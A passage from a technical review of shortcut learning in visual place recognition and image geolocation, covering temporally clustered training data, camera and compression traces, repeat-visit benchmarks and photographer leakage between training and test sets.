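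The same-time task may also have been too easy. Once every distant image is outside the margin, the loss is zero and the network stops learning. If images from the same drive are so alike that a slightly adjusted AlexNet can match them, the network could end up little better than it started, even if it learned nothing new about cars. Occlusion maps, covered in a later section, suggest that AlexNet responded to cars before training on the Pittsburgh images, so same-time training may have preserved this response instead of creating it.

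Painting the cars out of the same-time training images could distinguish between these explanations. If the cars cause most of the gap, recall should rise a long way towards 68.5%. If recall stays near 39%, the more likely cause is the lack of variation in light and season, or how easy the task is.

Two studies removed the influence of movable objects when matching images, but not when training the network. *Empty Cities* (2020) paints out vehicles and people and fills in the background. In simulated streets, movable objects slightly degraded NetVLAD's results. Painting them out brought descriptors of the same place closer together and pushed apart those of different places that contained the same objects. Muñoz and Dexter accounted for detected movable objects in an older method based on hand-designed features, and the recognition rate improved in every configuration where it was above about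 30%. Both results show that movable objects can mislead a matching system, but not how much of the 30-point gap in Pittsburgh came from cars.

### Newer networks and larger training sets

Later training sets include more dates. *GSV-Cities* (Ali-bey, Chaib-draa and Giguère, 2022) contains street-view images of about 67,000 places, each photographed on 4 to 20 different dates between 2007 and 2021. Many of the strongest recent networks were trained on it. Experiments with these networks resemble the Pittsburgh comparison, but they change other things besides the time of capture.

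Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Visual Place Recognition by Mining Temporal and Feature Neighborhoods*, studied training on a recording without known positions, where at first only images taken shortly after one another can be treated as matches. They got better results by adding matches from other parts of the recording after checking their geometry. Neighbouring frames share a viewpoint as well as parked cars, so the result is compatible with the explanation about cars but is not specific evidence for it.

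In *SelaVPR++* (2025), replacing GSV-Cities with a unified training dataset raised the same network's recall@1 from 81.3% to 94.7% on Nordland, where the season changes, but only from 92.6% to 93.3% on Pittsburgh. This shows that training data still matter a great deal for a modern network, although the two training datasets differ in more than the number of visits to each place.

*AdaptVPR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated the missing visits by using image generators to edit photos from GSV-Cities. The edits added snow, darkness, parked vehicles or traffic, and sometimes removed vehicles. Each edited photo kept its original location label. To check that the generator had not altered the buildings, a program matched distinctive points between the original and edited photos and rejected the edit if too few lined up. A second check rejected edits that looked too similar to the original.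 This left 160,000 new training images.

The researchers added these images to the training data of four recent networks without changing the networks' design. On a Nordland test that allows an error of only one frame, recall@1 rose by between 4.6 and 8.3 percentage points. On Pittsburgh photos, where the networks already scored above 92%, it rose by less than one point. The baseline scores came from the original papers or from released models, so small differences may reflect training details.

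The test most relevant to incidental objects uses San Francisco photos in which vehicles or crowds block much of the view. One of the networks, BoQ, improved from 43.4% to 52.6%, but the test has only 76 photos, so the gain is seven more correct answers. Chen and colleagues also trained BoQ on each kind of edit separately. Edits that added or removed objects also gave seven more correct answers, while edits that changed only the weather or light gave five more. A difference of two photos is too small to show that training with vehicles caused the improvement.

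Even networks trained on images from many dates respond to the way images from a particular visit look. Kim, Jung and Kim (2026), in *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?*, tested this by adding misleading images to the reference collection, taken on the same drive as the query but showing other places. In one test, the queries were daytime photos from Oxford, the correct reference images were taken at night, and the misleading images were daytime photos from more than 100 metres away.

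The recall@1 of AnyLoc, which uses the general-purpose network DINOv2 without training it on places, fell from 95.9% to 20.2%. SALAD, which trains DINOv2 further on GSV-Cities, stayed at 99.2%. This suggests that training on images from many dates makes a network less sensitive to how a place looks on a particular visit, although AnyLoc and SALAD also combine the network's outputs differently. Such training is not sufficient, however. MixVPR, which builds on an older network, was also trained on GSV-Cities, but its recall@1 fell from 89.9% to 65.1%. On Nordland, with summer queries and winter reference images, even SALAD fell from 84.1% to 43.3%.

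### Traces of the camera

Photos from the same visit can share a mark that does not come from any object in the scene. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied such marks by controlling how strongly the way each file had been compressed predicted its label. The task was to name the main object in ImageNet photos.

JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail. The researchers combined eleven quality levels with two ways of storing colour to get 22 settings. They randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 classes, then recompressed a chosen share of the training images with their class's setting and the rest with random settings. At 0%, the setting carried no information about the class. At 100%, the setting narrowed the options from 1,000 classes to about 45, so it was a weaker cue than a backpack that appears in only one room.

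The researchers trained a separate network at each strength of the correlation and tested it twice. On the original test photos, accuracy hardly changed when the correlation was weak but fell increasingly as it became stronger. On test photos compressed by the same rule as the training photos, accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation, so the networks that scored best on this test did worst on the original photos. A random split of a temporally clustered dataset resembles the second test, because the test images carry the same marks as the training images.

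The networks also became sensitive to traces that the researchers had not manipulated. As the link between compression and class grew stronger, a network's internal features became better predictors of whether a photo had been resized, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture. A network that learns to use one faint trace seems to become more responsive to faint traces in general.

In a variation, the researchers gave fixed settings to all the images of some classes and random settings to those of the others. This seemed to have a stronger effect than spreading the same amount of correlation across all classes. If this also holds for localisation, photographing half the places on many days may not make up for photographing the other half only once.

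A further experiment used natural differences between cameras. About 40 million images in LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, still carry information about the camera. Pictures of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and drew three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the association between camera data and topic was weak (0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1), natural (0.255) or strong (0.396).

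A network trained on each set to match images with captions then had to find pictures of the same thing taken with a different type of camera. The test compared searches where the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query with searches where they came from another type. The network trained on the strong association was affected most by this difference and was also the worst at recognising what a picture showed. Selecting images this way changes more than one property of the training data, so the experiment is less tightly controlled than the compression experiment, but its results point in the same direction.

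One phone with one compression setting filmed every room in the flat, so a model cannot identify the room from compression, but it can from exposure time and sensor sensitivity, which the phone adjusts to the light in each room. Compression and camera model are a greater risk when a different person photographed each place.

Stojnić and colleagues also tested a remedy. During training on the original ImageNet photos, they randomly changed colours, converted some images to greyscale and blurred others. The table shows, in percentage points, how much camera and file traces affected the network's results with and without these changes.

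| Measure | Standard training | With colour changes, greyscale and blur |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in naming the object | 78.2% | 77.3% |
| Effect of JPEG compression | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Effect of resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Effect of camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Blur alone noticeably reduced the effects of compression and resizing but had little influence on the traces of the camera itself. Stojnić and colleagues also added a layer to the finished network that made compression settings hard to read from its features. Together with the changes during training, this cut the effect of compression to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in total. The photos had only the weak correlations that ImageNet naturally contains, so the remedy may do less when each place has its own camera. It can also weaken useful cues, such as the colour of the walls in the study.

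Researchers have had a similar dispute about EEG experiments in which a classifier identifies the category of picture a person is looking at from electrical activity recorded on the scalp. If all the pictures of one category appear in a single block, the classifier could recognise when a signal was recorded instead of what the person saw, much as a network can recognise a visit instead of a room. Li and colleagues argued that this was the only reason an earlier study had been able to tell the categories apart. In reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) accepts that recording time can be a shortcut but disputes that it explains the earlier result. It reports that classifiers performed at or near chance on signals recorded between blocks, when the screen was blank, and in a repetition of Li and colleagues' experiment with rapidly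 changing pictures. It also objects that Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each person, which makes the influence of time larger than when data from several people are pooled.

### An agent that looks for a wall colour

Shortcuts can also affect systems that navigate buildings. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) trained a simulated robot to find objects such as a fridge, bed or sofa. The robot received camera images and a reward for reaching the target. An attempt succeeded if the robot ended it within about a metre of the target and with the target in view.

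In all 20 training houses, the kitchen had red walls, the bedroom green ones and the living room blue ones. The researchers removed windows and wall decorations and made all objects of the same kind look identical, so that colour was the only aspect of appearance that changed in the test. They ran 1,080 attempts per test condition in five houses with new layouts.

With the familiar colours, the agent succeeded in 68% of attempts. When only the walls of the target's room changed colour, the success rate fell to 30%. This drop alone does not show that the agent was looking for a colour, because an unfamiliar combination of colours and furniture might have confused it.

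The researchers therefore distinguished between two ways of repainting the other rooms. In "deceptive" tests, they gave another room the colour that the agent associated with the target, for example by painting the living room green when the agent had to find the bed. In "nondeceptive" tests, no room had that colour. Deceptive repainting reduced performance more, even when the nondeceptive tests changed more rooms. The agent also gave up sooner in deceptive tests, probably because it went straight to the wrong room and stopped there, whereas it explored the whole house when the colour was missing. Moving a cue to the wrong place is more informative than removing it, because the two explanations then predict different behaviour.

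Hoftijzer and colleagues reduced the problem without repainting the training houses. Their agent used CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in the same form. They computed the differences between CLIP's representations of phrases such as "red wall" and "blue wall", and added a randomly chosen difference to what the agent saw at each step. In a variant of the agent suited to this method, changing the colour of the target's room cut the success rate from 45% to 14% without the method, and from 39% to 30% with it. The method made the agent somewhat worse in houses with familiar colours, and someone must know and name the shortcut in advance.

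The agent's behaviour resembles *goal misgeneralisation*, a term from AI safety research for a system that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. In the deceptive tests, the agent still navigated competently, but towards a colour. It may have had the right goal and a wrong expectation about where to find the object. But in one example, it stopped when it saw the sofa in a green living room, although it should have been looking in the bedroom, and a wrong expectation alone is hard to reconcile with that. A network that names the room in a photo can use the same misleading cue, but it does not choose a series of actions, so there is less reason to describe its mistake as a wrong goal.

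### When a small set of local images helps

Training on images from a single visit can improve a model. In *The Overlooked Value of Test-time Reference Sets in Visual Place Recognition*, Zaffar, Nan and colleagues (2025) improved two strong networks by training them further on reference images of the test site. In many applications these images are available before anyone submits a query, so using them requires no new photography.

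The researchers began with BoQ and SALAD, both already trained on GSV-Cities. They created artificial queries by altering the appearance and viewpoint of the reference images, then trained the networks with a triplet loss similar to the one used in Pittsburgh. They used the known positions to identify matching images and similar-looking images from elsewhere. The learning rate was 0.0000001, so each step changed the network very little. Training took about one to five hours on one graphics processor.

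| Test set | BoQ before | BoQ after | SALAD before | SALAD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordland (summer references, winter queries) | 90.4% | 94.2% | 85.9% | 91.4% |
| AmsterTime (archive references, modern queries) | 61.9% | 65.6% | 58.7% | 59.9% |
| SVOX-Night (day references, night queries) | 97.1% | 98.8% | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| Eynsham (greyscale images) | 92.1% | 92.2% | 91.5% | 91.8% |

The figures are recall@1. The gains on Nordland and AmsterTime are the most relevant here because those reference sets are temporally clustered. Nordland's comes from one summer journey, and AmsterTime's consists of 1,231 archive photos, one for each modern query. Both networks did better on these datasets, whereas a network that had learned to rely on temporary details of the reference images should have done worse, because the test photos date from another season or era.

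However, much of the benefit did not depend on training with images from the site where the model was tested. Zaffar and colleagues also tested each version of BoQ at the other sites. The version trained further on SVOX images from Oxford reached 93.4% on Nordland, compared with 94.2% for the version trained further on Nordland. On AmsterTime, it reached 64.7%, compared with 65.6% for the AmsterTime version. Training on images from the same site added less than one percentage point in each case. The remaining gain of about three points came from something the further training had in common across sites, perhaps the additional training on altered images.

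Altering the appearance of the training images was essential. When the researchers changed only the viewpoint, BoQ's recall@5 fell from 83.5% to 76.2% on AmsterTime and from 95.9% to 91.1% on Nordland, which is worse than with no further training. When they changed only the appearance, it rose to 86.3% on AmsterTime and 97.8% on Nordland. The viewpoint-only training may have failed because its matching images shared the same light, colours and objects, as in the same-time training in Pittsburgh. Zaffar and colleagues suggest a different reason for Nordland. The camera there always looks along the track, so training on viewpoint changes may have diverted learning from the changes that mattered.

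The method also had advantages that a network trained from scratch on the film of the flat would lack. BoQ and SALAD had already learned from places photographed on many dates, and the tiny learning rate made it hard for them to lose what they had learned. The smallest reference set had 1,231 images of different scenes, whereas the film of the flat has 1,000 frames of five rooms. Altering the frames would also leave the backpack visible in the study.

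## Tests that return to the same places later

The obvious test of a model trained on one visit is to photograph the same places again on another occasion. If the network identifies the room correctly in 98% of the held-out frames from the first film of the flat but only 70% of the frames from a film made a month later, something it relied on has changed.

The best baseline for a later test is a second run filmed straight after the first, with new viewpoints but nearly the same objects and light. Even this run would lower the score slightly, because nobody holds a phone in exactly the same way twice. Comparing it with a run filmed a month later shows the effect of everything that changed in between. Repeating the comparison in similar and in different lighting helps to separate the effect of light from the effect of time.

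### Minutes and days later

Some of the earliest tests of this kind closely resemble the film of the flat. For *A Discriminative Approach to Robust Visual Place Recognition* (2006), Pronobis, Caputo and colleagues drove two robots through a one-person office, a two-person office, a kitchen, a corridor and a printer area. Each robot made two consecutive runs in cloudy weather, two in sunshine and two at night, taking 1,000 to 1,300 frames per run. These recordings became the IDOL database. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the five rooms using one run and tested whether it could name the room in each frame of another.

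The classifier was not a neural network. It turned each frame into a histogram that counted how often different brightness patterns, such as edges, occurred in it. A *support vector machine*, which is a kind of max-margin classifier, then separated the rooms. It measured the similarity of two histograms x and y as

K(x, y) = exp(−γχ²(x, y)),

where χ² is a measure of how much the histograms differ and γ controls how fast the similarity falls. These histograms ignore colour, so the classifier could not have used the red of a backpack. A small object also changes only a few of the counts, whereas sunlight and shadows can change edges all over the frame.

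For *Towards Robust Place Recognition for Robot Localization* (2008), Ullah, Pronobis and colleagues recorded a similar database, COLD, in laboratories in Saarbrücken, Freiburg and Ljubljana, using the same cameras in all three and spending two or three days at each. Their support vector machine compared frames by their distinctive points instead of whole-frame histograms. It matched each point in one frame to the most similar point in the other and averaged the similarities. A patterned bag with many distinctive points could therefore influence the comparison more than its size suggests. As in the main IDOL tests, the classifier learned from one run at a time.

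| Database | Same lighting, consecutive runs | Different lighting |
|---|---|---|
| IDOL, robot with camera at 98 cm | 95.5% | 71.9% |
| IDOL, robot with camera at 36 cm | 97.2% | 80.5% |
| COLD, Saarbrücken | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| COLD, Freiburg | 83.7% | 71.0% |
| COLD, Ljubljana | 88.0% | 80.0% |

The figures are the percentage of frames that the classifier assigned to the correct room. For IDOL, the last column is the average over the six combinations of training and test lighting. Accuracy fell by 17 to 24 percentage points in IDOL and by 8 to 13 in COLD.

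Many of the errors on consecutive runs occurred near the boundaries between rooms. Both databases label a frame by where the robot stood, so a frame taken in the corridor counts as "corridor" even if it shows the inside of an office. Freiburg's glass walls made this problem worse. Such errors have nothing to do with the passage of time, so results from later runs need to be compared with this baseline.

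The runs in different lighting usually took place on different days, so objects may have moved as well. Recording dates published by KTH, the Swedish university where the IDOL researchers worked, help to separate the effects of lighting and moved objects. The robot with the lower camera made its cloudy and night runs on the same day and its sunny runs three days later. Accuracy between cloudy and night runs was 80.4% in one direction and 78.2% in the other. Between cloudy and sunny runs, it was 88.8% and 87.5%. Changing from daylight to artificial light therefore reduced accuracy more than a change in the weather combined with three days of ordinary use of the rooms.

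The robot with the higher camera had its worst results, 61.3% and 67.1%, between night and sunny runs. These runs had both the greatest contrast in lighting and the longest gap, 16 days, so lighting, elapsed time or both could explain the results.

Training on two types of lighting worked better than training on one. For the robot with the higher camera, a classifier trained only on a night run got 76.1% of cloudy frames right, and one trained only on a sunny run got 77.9%. Training on both runs raised this to 88.4%, although neither was cloudy. For the other robot, training on a single run gave 78.2% or 87.5%, and training on both gave 90.5%. Using both runs also roughly doubled the number of training frames, which may explain some of the gain, but the result is consistent with the Pittsburgh experiment on training images from different times.

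### Months later

Pronobis and colleagues also had 3,264 photos of the same five rooms, taken with an ordinary camera on a tripod ten months before the robots' runs. Classifiers trained on these photos recognised the room in only about 50% of the robots' frames under similar lighting, compared with 20% for guessing.

The camera accounts for part of this loss. When the researchers trained on one robot's frames and tested on the other's, under similar lighting and within about two weeks, accuracy averaged 64%. The remaining difference of about 14 points includes the effects of the ten-month gap, the roughly one-metre spacing between tripod positions, and a rearrangement of the kitchen furniture that changed which part of the room the photos covered. It cannot be attributed to small objects that moved.

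For *Incremental Learning for Place Recognition in Dynamic Environments*, Luo, Pronobis and colleagues (2006) sent the same two robots through the rooms again, which removed the change of camera. The extended database, IDOL2, has 24 runs, four for each combination of robot and lighting. The researchers describe the second set as six months later, but by KTH's dates, matching early and late runs are four to six months apart. In between, people moved furniture and objects, and the two-person office was dramatically redecorated.

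Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on one run at a time, first on three runs from the early period, each in different lighting, and then on three from the later period. After each run, they tested it on six other runs, one for each combination of lighting and period. After one training run, the classifier did well on the test run recorded under the most similar conditions but worse on the other five. They concluded that it did not seem able to generalise from one run. After a second run, its accuracy also improved on test runs that matched neither training run.

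The same study offers some evidence that extra frames from one visit add little. In another experiment, the researchers divided each training run into five parts, each containing one of the five frames taken every second. Accuracy levelled off as they added more parts from the same run, which fits the earlier calculation for correlated frames.

### Rooms whose furniture has moved

The number of days between visits is a rough guide to how much a room has changed. Wald, Sattler and colleagues (2020) measured the change itself in *Beyond Controlled Environments*. Their benchmark, RIO10, contains repeated phone scans of ten indoor scenes, including offices, bathrooms and laundry basements. Only two or three of the 20 objects changed in a scene scanned over 369 days, while five or six of the 67 objects changed in another whose scans were at most one day apart.

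Each scene has one reference scan for training and several later scans for testing, so the training data are temporally clustered. The task is to estimate the camera's exact position and orientation. The researchers built a 3D model from every scan, then generated views of the old and new models from the position of each test image. Because both views have the same camera position, the differences between them come from the room and not from the viewpoint. The researchers measured three kinds of change:

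- Visual change compares the colours of the two views.
- Semantic change is the share of pixels that belong to a different object. If a moved sofa changes the object visible in 30 of 100 pixels, the semantic change is 0.3.
- Geometric change is the average difference in depth between corresponding pixels, in millimetres.

Wald and colleagues scored each estimated camera position by how far visible points in the scene would shift in the image if the camera stood there instead of at its true position. The table gives the share of images in which the average shift was below 15% of the image diagonal. "Small changes" means that at most 10% of the pixels belonged to a different object and the average depth difference was at most 30 millimetres. "Large changes" means that over 40% of the pixels belonged to a different object and the average depth difference was more than that. Both groups also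 had to meet limits on visual change.

| Method | Small changes | Large changes | Familiar viewpoints | New viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2-Net: matches learned image features to a 3D model | 73.5% | 24.4% | 77.5% | 40.7% |
| Grove v2: uses colour and depth to predict where each pixel lies in the room | 71.4% | 11.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| HF-Net, trained on the reference scans: matches learned features | 46.8% | 11.5% | 57.7% | 22.9% |
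| Active Search: matches hand-designed features | 40.5% | 11.3% | 44.2% | 23.6% |
| NetVLAD: finds the most similar reference image | 24.2% | 5.6% | 29.9% | 9.7% |

Image retrieval methods such as NetVLAD had the lowest scores, largely because they return the position of an existing reference image, which is rarely close enough to the true position, even in a room that has hardly changed. Grove v2's success rate fell the most between small and large changes, by about 60 percentage points, a loss of 84% of its successes. D2-Net lost two thirds of its successes but remained the most accurate of these methods on large changes.

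New viewpoints also made localisation considerably worse. The researchers excluded very blurred images and extreme viewpoints from both the small-change and large-change groups, but they did not match the groups for viewpoint or room. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore have causes other than change.

The benchmark also shows a failure much like the backpack example. If a sofa has moved and fills most of a photo, a method may locate the camera relative to the sofa's old position. This accounted for 14.9% of Active Search's failures and between 0.5% and 6.5% of the failures of the other methods tested. Active Search uses hand-designed features, so it did not learn to rely on sofas from the reference scans, and an object present during the reference visit can therefore mislead a method even without shortcut learning.

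Some of these photos are also practically impossible to locate. If a photo shows only a sofa that has moved since the only reference scan, it contains too little information about the room. Using sequences of 10 to 100 frames, which are likely to show more of the surroundings, improved the results considerably but did not solve the problem.

Results from HF-Net suggest that training on a single visit to each room does not have to make a model more fragile. The original model, trained on other data, succeeded on 22.6% of images with small changes and 2.2% of those with large changes. After further training on the ten reference scans, it succeeded on 46.8% and 11.5%. If this training had mainly taught it to rely on temporary objects, its success rate on large changes should not have risen fivefold. Zaffar and colleagues also improved networks by training them further on local reference images.

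### How current networks cope indoors

Networks have since been trained on much more varied data. In *LAPSE*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen place recognition methods on images that a four-legged robot took in a meeting room, a tea room, an office, a corridor and a lobby. The reference and test images always came from separate runs. In the first test, both runs had similar lighting. In the second, the reference images came from a bright daytime run and the test images from a run that began at dusk, when some lights were still on. A match counted as correct if the two camera positions were within half a metre of each other and their directions within 40 degrees.

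| Method | Recall@1, similar lighting | Recall@1, light to dark |
|---|---|---|
| NetVLAD (2016) | 90.9% | 56.3% |
| MixVPR (2023) | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| AnyLoc (2023) | 87.3% | 74.0% |
| SALAD (2024) | 87.9% | 71.3% |
| BoQ (2024) | 88.5% | 75.2% |
| MegaLoc (2025) | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| SAGE (2026) | 87.2% | 63.9% |
| DINOv2 without a place recognition method | 81.3% | 54.2% |

NetVLAD ranked first of the thirteen methods in similar lighting but twelfth when the lighting changed. A test on a separate run can therefore still give a misleading ranking if its conditions match those of the reference run.

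The second test leaves out the corridor, so the two columns do not cover the same scenes. In the four shared scenes, recall@1 averaged over all thirteen methods was about 91% when both runs were bright and 66% from light to dark. If a method could reach about 91% without the change in lighting, BoQ has closed roughly half of the gap between NetVLAD and that level. More recent methods did not continue this progress. MegaLoc, ImAge and FoL, all from 2025, and SAGE, from 2026, scored between 63.9% and 69.6% from light to dark.

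General pretraining is not enough, since DINOv2 alone came last in both tests. AnyLoc, which combines DINOv2's outputs in a more elaborate way, scored almost 20 points higher from light to dark. The choice of place recognition data also seems to matter. A version of CosPlace trained on GSV-Cities, where each place has images from several dates, scored 13 points higher from light to dark than a version trained on a San Francisco dataset, but only 2 points higher in similar lighting. However, the two versions also used different image sizes. More data did not always help, as SALAD's design scored 4 points lower from light to dark when trained on several datasets instead of GSV-Cities alone.

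Differences between the scenes suggest that light was the main cause of the drop. The office lights stayed on, and the room was about as bright in the evening. Average recall@1 there fell from 89.6% between two bright runs to 83.4% from light to dark. The meeting room became much dimmer, and its recall@1 fell from 97.2% to 58.4%. When both meeting-room runs were dark, recall@1 was 89.1%, so most of the loss came from the mismatch between bright and dim images rather than from dimness itself. Li and colleagues caution that viewpoints and temporary objects may also have differed between the runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of light.

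LAPSE cannot reveal the mistake that the backpack causes in the flat, because for each test image the methods searched only reference images from the correct scene. A photo of the tea room could not match an image of the office, even if both showed the same objects. AnyLoc's good result therefore does not contradict its collapse in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the collection also contained images of other places taken on the same drive as the query.

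Li and colleagues also trained a network on the nine combinations of scene and lighting one after another, and scored it by the share of correct reference images that it ranked ahead of the first wrong one. Ordinary training on each new combination lowered the scores on earlier ones by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Two methods that preserve the relationships between existing descriptors reduced this drop to less than 0.3 points. A network trained on one film of the flat could therefore lose some of what it learned if it is then trained further on a new film alone.

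Other recent work also treats indoor recognition as unsolved. *NYC-Indoor-VPR* (2024), a dataset of repeated visits to indoor scenes over a year, proved challenging for several leading methods. *AirRoom* (2025) describes recognising individual rooms as harder than outdoor place recognition, where it considers existing methods mature. Its method identifies a room by the objects in it, which makes sense if the furniture stays in place, but objects that people carry between rooms could cause errors.

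Even outdoors, performance depends on what has changed between visits. Before Zaffar and colleagues trained it further, BoQ scored much higher on Nordland, where the season changes, than on AmsterTime, which uses archive photos. Pretrained networks now handle some changes in appearance much better than before, but their scores on return visits still vary widely.

### Why a drop does not prove a shortcut

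If the network trained on the film of the flat does badly a month later, it may have relied on the backpack, which is now in the hallway. It may instead have relied on the window and shelves but failed to recognise them in evening light or from a new angle. Or the new photos may contain less information, for example because they are blurred or somebody has closed the curtains. Any of these would lower the score, but only the first involves a shortcut based on an incidental object.

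Changes to the room itself can also lower the score on a later visit. Replacing the shelves or painting the walls removes features that the network was right to use. In IDOL2, the redecoration of the office may have lowered the score of even a classifier that relied entirely on features that are usually permanent.

The night runs in IDOL2 can help narrow down the cause because they took place under artificial light only, so weather and the position of the sun should have little effect. An evaluator could train on one winter night run, test on the other winter night run from the same day, and then test on a summer night run by the same robot. Any further drop in accuracy on the summer run would come mainly from changes in people, objects, furniture and decoration. Leaving out the redecorated office would remove the largest known change to the rooms. Luo and colleagues averaged their results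 over different orders of the three lighting conditions, which does not isolate this comparison.

The network's errors can also help distinguish between the explanations. If it relies on the backpack, it should predict "study" mainly for hallway frames that show the backpack. If the evening light causes the errors, they should also occur in hallway frames without the backpack. Comparing frames from the same later visit keeps the date, the phone and most of the lighting constant, although frames with the backpack may also show a different part of the hallway.

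A good score on a return visit doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the model may be recognising the room by an object that hasn't moved, such as a backpack on a chair. Swapping objects between rooms, while keeping the light and camera position unchanged, can test for this.

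## Benchmark audits that separate training and test photos by source

When a benchmark has millions of photos from around the world, too many to retake, an evaluator can re-split the existing photos so that the test photos and reference images come from different people or cameras, and see how much the scores change. Jiang and colleagues did this for two geolocation benchmarks. A network called PLONK named the correct country for 73% of the test photos with the usual training data, but for 47% when it was trained without any images from the people who had taken the test photos.

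### The same photographers in training and test data

For each of five benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues checked how many test images came from a photographer who also had images in the benchmark's usual reference data. They treated the account that uploaded an image, which they looked up in public metadata, as its photographer.

| Benchmark | Test images | Photographers of the test images | Share taken by the ten most frequent photographers | Share whose photographer is also in the reference data |
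|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetView-5M | 210,122 | 5,318 | 18.3% | 98.2% |
| YFCC4k | 4,536 | 3,481 | 3.0% | 75.3% |
| YFCC26k | 25,600 | 13,018 | 2.5% | 70.2% |
| MP16-Reason-Test | 12,000 | 9,786 | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Im2GPS3k | 2,997 | 198 | 32.6% | 0% |

OpenStreetView-5M contains street-view images that volunteers uploaded to the platform Mapillary. The other four contain photos from Flickr. Im2GPS3k shares no photographers with its usual training set, MP-16, because MP-16's creators left them out. But only 198 people took the Im2GPS3k test photos, and ten of them took almost a third, so a method's score depends heavily on how well it handles a few people's photos. By contrast, MP-16 contains 534 of YFCC4k's test photos.

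Images by one photographer often share a camera, a region and a shooting style. A method can therefore locate a test photo by matching it to other images from the same account, which Jiang and colleagues call *photographer leakage*. Such matching may help with another photo by the same person from the same region, but not with one by a photographer who isn't in the training data.

### Why distance and intact sequences did not prevent it

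*OpenStreetView-5M* (Astruc, Dufour et al., 2024) points out that a small fleet of vehicles often takes all the street-view images of a region, so visible parts of a vehicle can reveal the location. GeoGuessr players, for example, recognise Ghana by a piece of duct tape on the roof rack of the Google car. To avoid this shortcut, the researchers kept every training image at least 1 km from every test image and put each sequence, a continuous series of images by one user, entirely in one of the two sets. They acknowledged that images taken from the same vehicle on different days could still end up in both sets, but expected the separation to limit such cases.

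The 1 km rule separates places, but one contributor can drive for hundreds of kilometres. Jiang and colleagues found that 86.9% of the test images at least 100 km from any training image still came from a photographer with images in the training set. Keeping sequences intact separates individual drives, and a visit-disjoint split separates visits, but regular contributors make many drives, often with the same car and camera.

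The size of OpenStreetView-5M, which has 4.9 million training images, does not prevent photographers from appearing in both the training and test sets either. Suppose a test photographer has 40 other images on the platform, and each has a 5% chance of entering the training set. The chance that at least one does is 87%, and it rises to over 99.9% if the makers build a larger dataset by including each image with a probability of 20%. Collecting more images from the same contributors therefore increases the overlap. Large datasets can also have the cruder problem of containing the same images in both sets. Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou (2023), in *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, examined a collection of satellite images with 280,741 training images and found that 93% of its validation images were also in the training set.

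### What happened when the photographers were different

In a *photographer-disjoint split*, no photographer supplies both reference and test images. Jiang and colleagues built one for OpenStreetView-5M by assigning each photographer to training, validation or testing. They kept the 1 km rule and matched the number of test images in each country to the official test set as closely as they could.

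The new training set had 4.0 million images, 82% as many as the official set, and the smaller size could lower accuracy by itself. The researchers therefore made a *size-matched control*, with the same number of images drawn at random from the official set. They compared models trained on each of the three sets using the same 126,972 test images.

| Method | Official training set | Size-matched control | Photographer-disjoint |
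|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK: learns which locations are likely for an image | 72.7% | 73.2% | 46.6% |
| Nearest-neighbour retrieval: copies the location of the most similar image | 70.1% | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| QuadTree classifier: picks a cell on a map of the world | 60.5% | 59.3% | 20.3% |

Removing images at random changed country-level accuracy, the share of test images for which the method gave the correct country, by little more than one percentage point. Compared with this control, separating training and test photos by photographer lowered accuracy by 26.6 points for PLONK, 27.2 for nearest-neighbour retrieval and 39.0 for the QuadTree classifier. PLONK's city-level accuracy fell from 5.1% to 0.2%.

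Removing a photographer's images from the training set also removes the places that only that photographer had visited. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 95,303 test images from map cells that still contained training images. The drops were only slightly smaller, at 24.8, 25.4 and 36.2 points. This does not rule out some effect of lost coverage, because the cells can be large, and a cell may have lost all its images near a test location but kept others farther away. They also tested 77,148 other official test images, whose photographers were still in the new training set. All three methods did slightly better on these than with the control, which makes a large effect of lost coverage less likely.

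Uncertainty estimates for these results must also account for photographers, because images by the same photographer are not independent. If a method fails on one, it will probably fail on others. Jiang and colleagues used a *bootstrap* over photographers. They drew test photographers at random, allowing repeats, kept all the test images of each one and recalculated the results. They did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the outcomes. For PLONK's drop of 26.6 points, this range was 22.8 to 30.4.

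Resampling individual images would have made the results look more certain than they were. On a subset of 5,000 images, PLONK's accuracy with the official training set was 73.6%, with an uncertainty range of 69.7% to 77.4%. The usual formula, which assumes the images are independent, gives a range of about 72.4% to 74.8%. The actual range is about three times as wide, roughly what 500 independent images would produce.

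For YFCC4k, the researchers changed only the database that the methods search, not the trained networks. From a database of 4.1 million images, they removed all 283,095 taken by photographers whose work appears in the test set. For the control, they removed the 467 test photos that the database contained, then deleted random images until the two databases were the same size.

GeoRanker retrieves similar images and uses a vision-language model to choose among candidate locations. With the original database, it placed 32.7% of the test photos within 1 km of the correct location. This fell to 25.1% with the control database and 12.1% with the test photographers' images removed. Most of the first drop probably comes from deleting the test photos, because a search of the original database could find the same photo it was meant to locate. The second drop measures the effect of the photographers'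 other images, but it understates photographer leakage because GeoRanker's networks had still learned from those images during training.

### How the rankings changed

The methods that lost accuracy had been among the best on both benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues compared them with zero-shot vision-language models, whose scores stayed the same because they use no reference images.

| Method | Official data: country accuracy | Rank of 11 | Photographer-disjoint: country accuracy | Rank of 11 |
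|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK | 73.6% | 1 | 46.9% | 4 |
| GeoRanker | 70.8% | 2 | 47.8% | 3 |
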